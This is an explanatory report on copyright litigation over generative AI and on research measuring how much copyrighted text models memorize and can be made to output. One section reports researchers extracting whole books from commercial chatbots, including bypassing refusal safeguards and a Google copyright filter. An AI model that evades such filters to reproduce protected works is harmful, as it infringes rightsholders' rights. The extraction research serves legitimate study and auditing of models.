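# Court rulings on whether AI model outputs are copies of protected works

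## How a model produces text, what counts as copying, and the main cases

Generative AI models sometimes return songs, articles or pictures from their training data, and since 2023 rightsholders in Europe and the United States have gone to court over it. GEMA, the German society that licenses music for composers, lyricists and publishers, gave OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT simple requests, such as asking for the chorus of the pop hit "Atemlos". ChatGPT returned the protected lyrics, sometimes exactly and sometimes slightly altered. GEMA sued over nine songs, and the Munich Regional Court I had to decide whether the model itself contained the lyrics, whether the chatbot's answer was a copy, and whether OpenAI or the user had made it. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*, reports that on 11 November 2025 the court found one reproduction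 in the model and another in the answer, and held OpenAI liable for both.

A week earlier the High Court in London had rejected most of a claim by the picture agency Getty Images against Stability AI, which makes an image generator. In June 2025 two federal judges in California had held that training language models on books was fair use, the US defence for some kinds of unlicensed copying. These outcomes partly contradict each other, but the judges were also considering different acts: copying works to train a model, keeping them in some form inside it, and showing them to users. To tell those acts apart, readers need some idea of how a model produces text.

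### Weights and next-token prediction

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. After "Twinkle, twinkle, little", nearly all the probability falls on "star", while after "My favourite colour is" it spreads over many words. Software then picks a token, usually with some randomness that favours the likelier ones, and adds it to the sequence. A chatbot writes its whole answer by repeating this process.

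The probabilities depend on the model's weights, also called parameters, which are numbers, often many billions of them, that training adjusts. The developer runs the model over a large collection of text, the training corpus. At each position, an algorithm compares the model's prediction with the actual next token, then shifts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. Training thus lowers the average of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), where xₜ is the token at position t. No step saves a document. The developer can delete the corpus after training, because the model needs only the weights to run.

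The same adjustment that captures a rule of grammar can also capture the second verse of a song, since both make the next token easier to predict. If a text occurs often in the corpus, the weights may end up giving each of its tokens a very high probability once the preceding ones are in place. Memorization is the state in which the weights allow a training work, or a large part of it, to come out nearly word for word. The arithmetic shows how sharply this differs from chance. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

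p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Suppose a verse has 100 tokens. If the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.5, it will produce the whole verse about once in 10³⁰ attempts. At 0.99 per token, it will do so in about 37 of 100 attempts. A long verbatim match is therefore strong evidence that the weights make that sequence likely, unless the text is predictable anyway, like a list of the months, or the user has pasted it into the request. Because the model chooses tokens with some randomness, one request can produce an exact verse and the next a verse with a few words changed.

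Regurgitation is when a model's output contains memorized material. Extraction is deliberately prompting or measuring a model to find out what it has memorized. GEMA did a simple form of this when it sampled ChatGPT. Image and music generators often use different procedures from text models to produce pixels or sound, but training also sets their weights, and they can regurgitate too.

### Three routes to the user

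A model can output a protected text memorized in its weights, as in the Munich lyrics case. The provider's system need not hold the lyrics as readable text anywhere before the model generates them token by token.

A chatbot can also answer from a page that it fetches when the user asks a question, which is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The software turns the question into a search, collects one or more pages, and places their text in the model's input together with the question. The model then writes its answer with the same next-token loop. Its weights may contain nothing from the page, which may have been published that morning. Depending on the question and the provider's instructions, the answer may quote the page at length, paraphrase it or use a single fact from it. Like Company v Google, a Hungarian case about news articles and Google's chatbot Gemini, concerns this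 kind of answer. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026), by an adviser to the Court of Justice of the EU, found nothing to support the assumption that Google had trained its models on the publisher's articles.

Finally, a hosting service or search engine can serve stored files without a generative model. A hosting service keeps uploaded files and sends them out byte for byte, while a search engine keeps copies of pages or pictures so that it can index them and show extracts. In these cases the parties agree that a copy exists and where it is, so they argue about permission and responsibility. US developers rely on older rulings about image search and Google's book scanning. The Copyright Alliance (2026), a rightsholders' group, argues in its brief in the New York litigation against OpenAI that those cases were different.

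A reader who recognizes a paragraph in a chatbot's answer usually cannot tell whether it came from the model's weights or from a fetched web page, and a chatbot with web search can draw on both in the same reply. To prove memorization, a claimant therefore has to rule out the possibility that the system looked the text up.

### The legal terms

Reproduction is the copyright term for making a copy, in whole or in part and in any form. The EU's InfoSoc Directive of 2001 gives rightsholders control over reproduction, including indirect and temporary copies. US law also gives copyright owners the exclusive right of reproduction. It defines a copy as a material object in which a work is fixed and from which people can perceive it, directly or with the help of a machine. Under both laws, an object can be a copy even if a person can't read the work by looking at it.

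Communication to the public is a separate EU right that covers giving the public access to a work. One form is making a work available on demand, so that people can access it where and when they choose. A provider may infringe this right as well as the reproduction right. In its second ruling for GEMA, against the music generator Suno, the Munich court found that delivering the songs to users through outputs made them available to the public, according to CMS's *GEMA v. Suno* (2024, since updated).

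The text and data mining (TDM) exception, in Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive, permits copying of lawfully accessible works for automated analysis that generates information such as patterns, trends and correlations. Rightsholders can opt out by reserving their rights, as GEMA had done. The exception covers reproduction but not communication to the public. Developers and rightsholders disagree about whether it also covers copies that remain in a model's weights.

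Fair use is a US defence that can make unlicensed copying lawful. Courts decide whether it applies by weighing four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken, and the effect on the market for the work. The result depends on the evidence in each case, so a developer can win because the claimants failed to prove harm, and a later developer may not be able to count on the same result.

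The Like Company case also involves a right specific to press publishers. Article 15 of the 2019 directive gives them control over certain online uses of their publications by internet services, in addition to any copyright in the articles.

### Reproduction and retrieval

People often say that a model reproduces a text when it generates memorized words from its weights. They say that a system retrieves a text when it fetches an existing one from a page or database to answer a question, as a search engine does. The distinction is useful for deciding where to look for evidence, which is in the weights in the first case and in a web page and a server's memory in the second.

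Developers often deny that either word fits. OpenAI told the Munich court that ChatGPT essentially strings together the most likely words and so does not always give the same response. Suno argued that its model represents only mathematical patterns and relationships derived from the training data. Pinsent Masons' *Munich court rises to prominence in AI copyright litigation* describes a similar view among some copyright experts, that a model stores information in atomised form and assembles it only when prompted. Hendrix's *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (2026) reports that, in New York, OpenAI and Microsoft say their models "learn" from works instead of reproducing them. On these accounts, the model composes an output anew even when the result matches an existing song.

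This is largely right as a description of the mechanism, since the weights do not store any song as a separate file and the model does compute each token anew. But it does not settle whether the law should call the result a copy. According to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, the Munich judges thought it irrelevant that the model held the lyrics as probability values rather than plain text, because the lyrics could be extracted again.

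Retrieval may also infringe copyright. Retrieval describes what a machine does, while reproduction is a legal conclusion about the result, so a single act can be both. A system that fetches an article makes at least a temporary copy, and may make another by repeating the article in its answer. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, took this position in a brief to the New York court supporting neither side. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, summarises the brief as saying that training the models behind ChatGPT was likely fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers likely is not. If a provider shows that a passage came from a web page, the court must examine a different copy, and the provider still has to defend it.

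There are four places where a copy may arise:

- the training corpus, when a developer downloads, converts and keeps works for training;
- the weights, if they have memorized a work;
- the output, if the answer, picture or recording takes protected expression from a work;
- the text fetched for an answer, which a RAG system holds while the model writes.

A finding about one kind of copying does not carry over to the others. The Munich court, for example, accepted that the text and data mining (TDM) exception covered the preparation of OpenAI's corpus but refused to extend it to the lyrics in the model. In Bartz v Anthropic, the California judge approved the training but left the claim over Anthropic's pirated copies of the books for trial.

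### The main cases

| Case | Court and date | Works at issue | Result | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEMA v OpenAI | Munich Regional Court I, 11 November 2025 | Lyrics of nine songs | Copies in the weights and in the outputs | On appeal at the Munich Higher Regional Court; no known decision |
| GEMA v Suno | Munich Regional Court I, 31 July 2026 | Six songs | Largely for GEMA | Not final at last report |
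| Getty Images v Stability AI | High Court, London, 4 November 2025 | Pictures | No secondary copyright infringement | Before the Court of Appeal; no known decision |
| Like Company v Google | Court of Justice of the EU, Advocate General's opinion of 3 November 2026 | News articles | Provider could be liable for infringing answers | Judgment to come |
| Bartz v Anthropic | Northern District of California, 23 June 2025 | Books | Training was fair use; claims over pirated copies went forward | Settled |
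| Kadrey v Meta | Northern District of California, 25 June 2025 | Books by thirteen authors | Training was fair use on the evidence presented | Authors requested permission to appeal in June 2026 |
| Concord v Anthropic | Northern District of California, hearings on 21 and 30 October 2026 | Lyrics of 499 songs | None yet | Summary judgment motions pending |
| New York Times v OpenAI, with the authors' cases | Southern District of New York, motions of September 2026 | News articles and books | None yet | Summary judgment motions pending |

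Both Munich rulings come from a court of first instance. OpenAI's appeal was still pending on 31 July 2026, when *KI-Urteil* (2026), a report on the German music site laut.de, covered the Suno judgment. The Suno case involved "Atemlos" again, along with "Daddy Cool", "Rasputin", "Big in Japan", "Forever Young" and "Mambo No. 5". GEMA had given the generator the original lyrics, the title and a musical style, but no instructions about melody, harmony or rhythm. Any match in the lyrics was therefore partly due to GEMA's prompts, so the tunes were stronger evidence. The judges applied German law to the service's operation and US law to the training, which took place in the United States.

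The English ruling is narrow. Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* records that Getty accepted by the time of trial that it had no evidence of training in the United Kingdom, and that it abandoned its claims about training and outputs. The remaining copyright claim was for secondary infringement, which in English law covers importing or dealing in an article that one knows, or has reason to believe, is an infringing copy. Getty lost that claim and won only a limited finding on trade marks. It received permission to appeal on the copyright point on 16 December 2025, according to Shepherd and Wedderburn's *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025). Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* announced the Court of Appeal hearing in 2026.

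An Advocate General's opinion gives the judges of the Court of Justice a reasoned proposal but does not bind them. Szpunar advised them to focus on the use of fetched articles and treat the questions about training as hypothetical, though he also gave provisional views on those questions. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* presents the opinion as a signal that developers should prevent their systems from reproducing news articles.

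In the United States, the two decided cases concern books. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Right to Use Copyrighted Books to Train AI Models* (2025) describes the split ruling in Bartz, and *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements* (Mills, 2026) puts the later settlement at $1.5 billion. PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026) notes that Meta won Kadrey on a record with no evidence of market harm. MediaPost's *Authors Seek To Appeal Pro-Meta Ruling Over AI Training* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs have asked to appeal.

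The pending music case goes further than either, because the publishers want a ruling on the output of Anthropic's model Claude as well as on its training, according to PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026). Judge Eumi Lee heard argument on 21 October 2026 but did not decide. Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer': Fair Use Fight Irks Anthropic Judge* reports that at a further hearing nine days later, the judge complained of not getting clear answers about the categories of output in dispute. Separate claims by music publishers over more than 20,000 songs failed on 4 November, but the publishers may amend them and try again, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*.

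The New York litigation is the largest of the group. A dozen suits by newspapers, authors and others were combined before Judge Sidney Stein in April 2025, and the publishers among the claimants assert rights in 10.8 million works. In September 2026 both sides asked for a decision without trial, and on 6 November Stein accepted 56 briefs from outside organisations and individuals.

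## How much protected material models hold, and how it is measured

How much of a book a language model has memorized depends on the book and the model. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the models it examined had memorized little of most books, but one had memorized a few famous novels almost completely. Rightsholders say that a model stores their works, while developers say that it holds only statistical patterns, and the paper found that each description fits some books. A court therefore needs evidence about a particular work in a particular model. The first US rulings had little such evidence. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) notes that the plaintiffs in Bartz and Kadrey did not show that the models could output substantial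 copies of their books.

### Why some passages stay in the weights

Much of what a model learns in training is general patterns such as grammar and stock phrases, but a novel or a song departs from the most predictable wording every few words. A model can assign those words a high probability only if its weights encode something specific to the passage. Training on a text once makes its wording only slightly more likely, and later training on other texts may cancel the effect. If the corpus contains hundreds of copies, the effects add up. Famous works are the most likely to be memorised, since many websites quote them and a large corpus may hold several copies of the same book.

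According to *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026), Nicholas Carlini and co-authors showed in 2021 that prompts could make GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, output sequences from its training data, particularly sequences that appeared there more than once. Carlini's group then found in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) that memorization grows with model size, the number of duplicates in the data and prompt length. The growth is log-linear, so multiplying any one of these by ten adds a roughly constant amount to the share of text that researchers can extract. The effect of size held when the group repeated the test on other families of models, but the effect of duplication was less regular because of peculiarities in the training sets.

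Later measurements also show that more text can be extracted from larger models and with longer prompts. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) tested 10,000 emails from the training data of Pythia, a family of research models. The standard test extracted 0.76% of them from the 1-billion-parameter model, 1.3% from the 2.8-billion-parameter model and 3.07% from the 12-billion-parameter model. A longer prompt helps because it identifies the passage more precisely. When Cooper and colleagues prompted Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with 50-token excerpts from Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, they could extract passages covering about 12.5% of the novel. With 800-token excerpts, they could extract nearly 80%.

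Researchers still can't fully explain why a model memorizes one text and not another. Models of similar size from different developers hold very different amounts of the same book, and newer Llama models generally hold more than older ones of the same size. Some of this variation depends on the developer's training choices, such as whether to remove duplicates from the corpus.

### How researchers measure extraction

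The standard test, discoverable extraction, takes a 100-token passage from the training data and gives the model the first 50 tokens (about 37 words), called the prefix. Software then continues the text by picking the most likely token at each step. If the next 50 tokens it produces exactly match the rest of the passage, the passage counts as extracted.

A test that always picks the most likely token is repeatable and takes little compute, but it can miss memorized text. Hayes and colleagues give an example in which the output matched the original for 36 tokens. The model ranked the correct 37th token second, so the output diverged from the original and never returned to it. With random sampling, the same model would have produced the whole 50-token passage in 16.2% of attempts.

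Probabilistic extraction measures that percentage directly. Researchers run the model over the full passage, read off the probability it gives to each correct token, and multiply these together. They don't have to generate any text. If p is the resulting probability for one attempt, the chance that the passage appears at least once in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A user therefore needs n ≥ log(1 − q) / log(1 − p) attempts to reach a chance of q. For the passage with p = 0.162, 17 attempts give a 95% chance.

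Small differences per token have very large effects on long passages:

| Probability of each correct token | Chance of a 50-token passage | Chance of a 200-token passage | Attempts for a 95% chance of the 200-token passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 61% | 13% | 21 |
| 0.95 | 7.7% | 0.0035% | about 85,000 |
| 0.90 | 0.5% | less than one in a billion | about 4.2 billion |

Some tokens in a real passage are easier to predict than others, but the probability of the whole passage is still the product of its token probabilities. In their study of books, Cooper and colleagues counted a 50-token passage as extracted if the model's probability of generating it was at least 0.1%, which corresponds to a geometric average of about 0.87 per token.

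Requiring an exact match also leaves out text with a word or two changed, like some of the lyrics that ChatGPT returned to GEMA. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds up the probabilities of continuations that differ from the original by only a few tokens. For one passage of *The Great Gatsby*, an early Llama model had a 14.3% chance of producing the exact wording, and two close variants raised the total to at least 35.8%. In a test of Wikipedia passages on OLMo 2 32B, a model whose training data is public, counting near matches raised the extractable share from 1.42% to 2.57%.

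### Telling storage from prediction

Cooper and colleagues measured how likely a long match is without memorization by running their test on a novel published after Meta had trained Llama 3.1. Apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations, the model had about a one in 10 quadrillion chance of producing even the likeliest 50-token passage, an average of roughly 0.5 per token. A fluent model can narrow down the next word a good deal, but not nearly enough to reproduce a page it has never processed, so a long match points to memorization.

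Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) argue in *How much do language models memorize?* that an output alone doesn't prove memorization. A model can add two numbers correctly without having seen that sum in training, and a suitable prompt can make it output almost any string. The researchers also trained small models on web text with all duplicates removed. Once the training set was large enough, they extracted training passages no more often than passages the models had never seen. The models' general ability to predict text therefore explained all the successful extractions in that experiment.

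One way to answer the objection is to measure how often a model matches text it has not seen and subtract that rate. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) compared 5,000 Wikipedia passages from OLMo's training data with 5,000 from entries dated after the training cutoff. When the model continued a passage for ten tokens, it matched 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the later ones, so about a quarter of the apparent memorization would also be found in unseen text. For 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%. The second figure came from a single match, whose text turned out to be in the training data. The researchers suggest that studies like Morris's may have mistaken near-copies of training text for unseen text. Even without that problem, a result for passages that occur once in a large corpus does not carry over to a hit song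 that occurs hundreds of times.

Match length has become a practical issue for litigants. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, another 2026 paper, reports that modified versions of commercial models reproduced up to 85–90% of some copyrighted books. After current and prospective plaintiffs asked about using that paper in court, Cooper (2026) disputed the figure in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* counts any run of five words that also appears somewhere in the book, and it pools matches from 100 outputs per excerpt. Its prompts also contained detailed summaries of the excerpts. A phrase like "two cups on the table" could match by coincidence, or because the summary supplied the words. For 24 of the 243 book-model pairs, the paper reports coverage of 20–51% even though no single output matched its excerpt for more than 20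 words in a row.

Cooper accepts that the paper's longest matches, of up to about 460 words, are real extraction. But the paper does not run the same procedure on books published after the models were trained, so nobody can tell how much of the 85–90% is false. Cooper also co-wrote five of the other studies discussed here, including both large studies of books, so much of this evidence comes from overlapping teams of researchers.

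### Books in open-weight models

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so researchers can compute the probability it assigns to any passage. Cooper and colleagues tested 14 such models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers are known to have used for training. They picked 100 of the books at random, and the other 100 included works by the Kadrey claimants, popular titles and some obscure ones. In each book, they tested a 100-token passage starting every ten characters, then calculated how much of the text fell within at least one extractable passage.

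For most books this coverage was below 2%, even in Llama 3.1 70B, the model that had memorized the most. *Sandman Slim*, a novel by the lead claimant in Kadrey, was below 0.4% in every model. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorized effectively all of George Orwell's *1984* and about 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. For 43% of the Harry Potter book, the model would produce the right continuation at least half the time. Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*, one of the books picked at random, reached 49% in Llama 3.1 70B but about 4% and 6% in similarly sized models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba.

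Each coverage test starts with a fresh piece of the original, so high coverage does not mean that a model can recite a book from beginning to end. To test this, the researchers gave Llama 3.1 70B only the first few words of the Harry Potter book and let it continue from its own output. It generated a nearly exact copy of all 304 pages, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. Its only help was the chapter headings, which the software inserted because the model tended to stop at the end of a chapter. The researchers call this an extreme case that does not represent most of the books they tested.

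How much of a book counts as memorized also depends on the threshold researchers choose. Cooper and colleagues later compared books in the training data with newer books by the same authors, and counted a passage as memorized if the model was more likely to produce it than anything in the newer book. By this measure, Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 68.5% of Dan Brown's *The Da Vinci Code*. However, the model was extremely unlikely to output many of those passages. For a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹, the strictest threshold in the study, a user sending a thousand requests per second would need nearly seven times the age of the universe for a 95% chance of seeing it. Within 100,000 attempts, the researchers could expect to extract only 12.3% of the novel word for word. The 68.5% figure is relevant to claims about what the weights contain, whether or not the law treats that as a copy, but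 claims about what users receive need evidence closer to the 12.3% figure.

### Books in commercial models

Companies that sell access to a chatbot usually train it to decline requests for protected text and add filters that block it in the output. To find out whether models would reproduce books despite these safeguards, Ahmed and colleagues tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They tried to extract eleven books still in copyright in the United States and two in the public domain. They supplied only a short piece of each book's opening, then repeatedly asked the model to continue. They counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words, in the right order.

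The results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* were as follows:

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage | Cost of the run | Safeguards bypassed at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 | No |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 | No |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 | Yes |

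Gemini and Grok complied with a plain request to continue the book. In early runs, a Google filter against reciting copyrighted text interrupted Gemini's output, but the researchers found a way around it. GPT-4.1 refused to continue at the end of the first chapter, after producing about 3,200 words of the book.

The table shows each model's best run, and the settings differed between models, so it does not rank the companies. Most of the experiments recovered 10% of a book or less. As a check, the researchers tried a novel published in July 2025, after all four models were trained, and could not get any of them to continue it. They told the companies about their findings in September 2025, and three months later the method still worked on some of the systems.

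### Total storage capacity

Other research measures how much information a model can hold in total. Morris and colleagues define memorization in terms of compression. A text to which a model gives probability p can be stored in −log₂ p bits using that model, so a text the model predicts well takes few bits. They measure memorization as the number of bits the tested model saves compared with a reference model that represents general knowledge of the language. Suppose the reference model gives each token of a 50-token passage a probability of 0.5. The passage then takes 50 bits. If the tested model gives each token a probability of 0.99, the passage takes less than one bit, so the model has memorized about 49 bits of it.

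Researchers measured capacity by training small models on random sequences, which have no general patterns to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each sequence 704. As the training set grew, the amount memorized rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. An earlier estimate, from tests with invented facts, was about 2 bits per parameter, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4. The result depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found only about 0.8 bits per parameter in a test with random labels.

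These figures show that a model cannot store most of its training data. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can hold 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues mention a model of that size trained on about 7 terabytes of text, nearly 2,000 times as much. Developers can fairly cite this against the idea that a model is an archive of everything it was trained on.

But a large model has plenty of room for a few famous works. By the same estimate, a model with 70 billion parameters can hold about 31.5 gigabytes. The first Harry Potter book has about 77,000 words and takes up less than half a megabyte as plain text, so 100 books of that length would need less than 0.2% of the capacity. This calculation is rough because it applies a measurement from small models and random data to a much larger model trained on real text. The 31.5 gigabytes is also an upper limit on the space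 available for books, because the same weights have to hold everything else the model has learned.

Averages can hide works that a model has memorized almost in full. Cooper and colleagues could extract only about 0.6% of randomly chosen Books3 passages from Llama 3.1 70B, though that model had memorized nearly all of *1984*. If all the books were equally long, a model could reach that average by memorizing about 1,200 of them in full and nothing of the rest. A low average is therefore no defence against a claim about a particular book. But it makes it harder for authors to sue as a class, because each would have to show what the model had memorized from their own work.

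### What the measurements cannot show

None of these studies measured how often memorized text appears in ordinary use. Researchers choose prompts that are likely to work, and the standard test gives the model half of a passage to obtain the other half. The test can also overstate what a typical user would see. With one prompt per email, it extracted 1.3% of the emails from the Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, but Hayes and colleagues calculated that a user with normal random sampling would need more than 17 attempts per email to have an even chance of extracting as many. However, popular services have many users, and if a million people entered the same prefix, a passage with a probability of 0.1% would appear about 1,000 times. Researchers would need the provider's logs to find out how often people enter such prompts.

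A model's weights may contain a text even when extraction fails. GPT-4.1 usually stopped after one chapter because it refused to continue, but it may have memorized later chapters too. These tests also do not detect an output that reproduces a work's plot or characters without its wording. After the commercial models stopped reproducing a book, they often wrote new text with the same names and events, which Ahmed and colleagues did not count as extraction.

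A long match is strong evidence that a passage was in a model's training data, but it does not show where the text came from or whether anyone owns it. Cooper and colleagues tested Microsoft's Phi 4, which was not trained on whole copyrighted books, on Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. They could extract text from four short stretches of the book, all widely copied quotations, including passages from the King James Bible and a line from a 2004 speech by Barack Obama. The seven largest models in the study had all memorized the same two parts of *Beloved*, which contain famous lines that many websites quote. A claimant may still have to show that the matched passage is protected and that the developer copied the book itself, not a web page that quoted it.

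## Whether a trained model is itself a copy

Even if a model is very likely to output a protected text, a court may still have to decide whether the model's weights are legally a copy of that text. If they are, a developer may infringe copyright by keeping, offering or distributing the model, whatever users do with it. The Munich Regional Court has twice held that a model's weights contained copies of songs. The High Court in London held that an image generator's weights were not an infringing copy, but the claimant had not tried to prove that the model had memorized any of its pictures. No US court has decided this question.

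### The Munich ruling on song lyrics

OpenAI told the Munich judges that its models do not store or copy specific training data, and that their parameters reflect patterns learned from the whole dataset. The judges had to decide whether this was true of nine songs. Taylor Wessing (2025), a law firm that has translated parts of the judgment, sets out how they got from ChatGPT's answers to a finding about the weights:

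1. OpenAI had trained its models on the lyrics.
2. Simple requests to ChatGPT, running on the models GPT-4 and GPT-4o, brought the lyrics back, in large parts word for word.
3. The songs were too long and complex for coincidence to explain the match.
4. The weights therefore had to contain the lyrics in a form from which the model could reproduce them.

The third step most needs evidence, and the tests on books support it, because Llama 3.1 was extremely unlikely to produce a long passage from a novel published after its training. Song lyrics are somewhat easier to guess than a novel because they repeat lines and rhyme, so reproducing two lines of a simple chorus would prove less than reproducing a whole song.

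The judges also drew on computer science research, which had persuaded them that training usually extracts information from texts but sometimes carries the texts themselves over into the parameters. CMS's *GEMA vs. OpenAI* adds that the court mentioned repetition in the training data as one possible cause. In the judges' view, "it can remain open how memorization works in detail". Whether OpenAI called it storing, copying or reflecting the relationships between tokens would not change the result, because the model could still output the lyrics.

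Article 2 of the InfoSoc Directive gives authors control over direct or indirect reproduction "by any means and in any form", and section 16 of the German Copyright Act contains the national version of this right. As CMS explains, German law counts any material representation of a work as a reproduction if it can make the work perceptible to the human senses, directly or indirectly. A printed lyric sheet does this directly, while a vinyl record does it indirectly because the listener needs a record player. The judges treated the model like the record, with the prompt as the extra step needed to make the lyrics perceptible. They considered it irrelevant that the lyrics existed only as probability values spread across many parameters.

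The court's finding that the model contains copies applies only to the nine songs, not to everything in the training corpus. GEMA would have to prove memorization separately for any other song. The court accepted that a developer can turn a text's syntax, common terms and semantic relationships into parameters without copying the text.

### Suno and the comparison with MP3 and JPEG files

The same argument was harder to make about music, because GEMA's claim against Suno covered only the compositions, and a music generator does not reproduce a recording note for note the way a chatbot reproduces a verse. According to a summary of the judgment in the legal publication Conventus Law, Suno prepared its data by breaking each recording into small numeric units and rounding the values to a limited set of levels, which discards fine detail. The finished model therefore does not contain the recordings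 themselves. Suno concluded that the model stored only mathematical patterns.

The judges replied that a model memorizes a work if its parameters take over at least part of the work's content, in addition to patterns and correlations. They did not require an exact copy, because audio models lose detail by design, and they asked what the model had taken over rather than how much. This threshold is lower than in the OpenAI case, where the court had described the lyrics as taken over "completely". The lower threshold suits musical works, because listeners can recognize a melody when another singer performs it with other instruments, so a model can keep the melody even if it loses everything particular to the original recording.

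GEMA had to show that the melody came from the model and not from its own prompts, which included the original lyrics. The court reasoned that lyrics influence the rhythm, because stressed syllables have to fall on stressed beats, but do not determine the melody, since the same words could be set to entirely different music. Because the output had the original melody, the court concluded that it could only have come from the model.

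Suno also objected that GEMA had entered each prompt between 4 and 176 times. The judges distinguished repetition from steering, which means using evaluative or suggestive prompts to push the model towards a particular result. If a user repeats the same prompt, the input, the parameters and the resulting probabilities stay the same. This fits the way these generators work, since the network's calculations are deterministic and the only random step is the software's selection from their results. A song that appears once in 176 attempts does so because the weights already gave it a small probability.

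More attempts make an accidental match more likely, but the chance stays small over 176 attempts if such matches are rare enough. A match that would happen by accident once in a million attempts has about a 1 in 5,700 chance of happening at least once in 176. Researchers could test whether accidental matches between melodies are that rare by using songs released after the model was trained. The court refused to appoint an expert because Suno had neither engaged with the memorization studies in evidence nor offered another explanation for the matches. It accepted one matching output per song as enough.

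Suno's remaining factual argument was that its model's parameters could not hold even 1% of the training data. The judges answered that GEMA had claimed only that the model stored these six songs, and that Suno itself had described how popular songs recur in training data. Research on capacity supports the judges, since a large model that cannot hold most of its corpus still has ample room for a few famous works.

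The court used two file formats to explain how scattered and incomplete information can still be a copy. An MP3 encoder discards sounds that listeners would hardly notice. A progressive JPEG file stores a picture in several passes, from coarse to fine, so the information about any one part of the picture is scattered through the file. Lawyers do not doubt that an MP3 of a song is a copy of it, even though nobody can see a picture or hear a song by looking at the numbers in such a file.

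Suno argued that a reproduction requires a stable storage state that someone can address directly, whatever the context, and play back repeatedly. The court thought the model met this condition for anyone with full access to its parameters. It added that the reproduction right does not require repeatable playback.

The analogy has limits. An MP3 file encodes one recording, and any player will return that recording without further information. A generative model encodes many works and a great deal of general knowledge in the same numbers, and it needs a prompt. Measuring memorization in bits gives a way to check how far the comparison holds. The table shows roughly how much further information someone would need to specify the exact text of a 200-token song:

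| What is available | Probability of each correct token | Further information needed |
|---|---|---|
| A model that has memorized the song | 0.99 | 3 bits |
| A model that predicts it only from general knowledge | 0.5 | 200 bits |
| No model, and a vocabulary of 100,000 equally likely tokens | 0.00001 | 3,300 bits |

In the first row, nearly all the information comes from the weights, as it would from a compressed file. In the second, the model supplies knowledge of the language, but someone else still has to supply the song. The court's comparison is therefore sound for works a model has memorized strongly, but it would be misleading as a description of the whole training corpus.

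### Getty Images and the imported model

In the English case, Getty withdrew its claims about the training and outputs of Stability AI's image generator, Stable Diffusion, on the first day of closing submissions, according to A&O Shearman's *AI models trained abroad do not infringe when deployed in the UK*. This left the claim for secondary infringement under section 22 of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, which depended on whether Stability had imported an "article" that was an "infringing copy".

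The judge agreed with Getty that an "article" can be something intangible, such as a downloadable model. The Act defines copying to include storing a work in any medium by electronic means, and cloud storage did not exist when Parliament passed it. The judge saw no reason why protection should lapse because storage technology had changed.

Getty lost its argument that Stable Diffusion was an "infringing copy". The judge started from the principle that an infringing copy must be a copy. In an earlier case, Sony v Ball, a memory chip briefly held a copyright work, and the court treated the chip as an infringing copy only during that time. Getty could not show that Stable Diffusion's weights had ever contained one of its pictures. It relied instead on the training process, which had exposed the weights to infringing copies. The judge held that this was not enough, even though the copying took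 place while the model was being made.

The factual findings came largely from the parties' experts, who explained that a model of this kind learns the statistics of patterns in its training images and does not store the images. The dataset took up about 220 terabytes and the weights 3.44 gigabytes, so the data was roughly 64,000 times larger than the model. Stable Diffusion therefore could not have stored all its training images, but its weights were easily large enough to hold a few.

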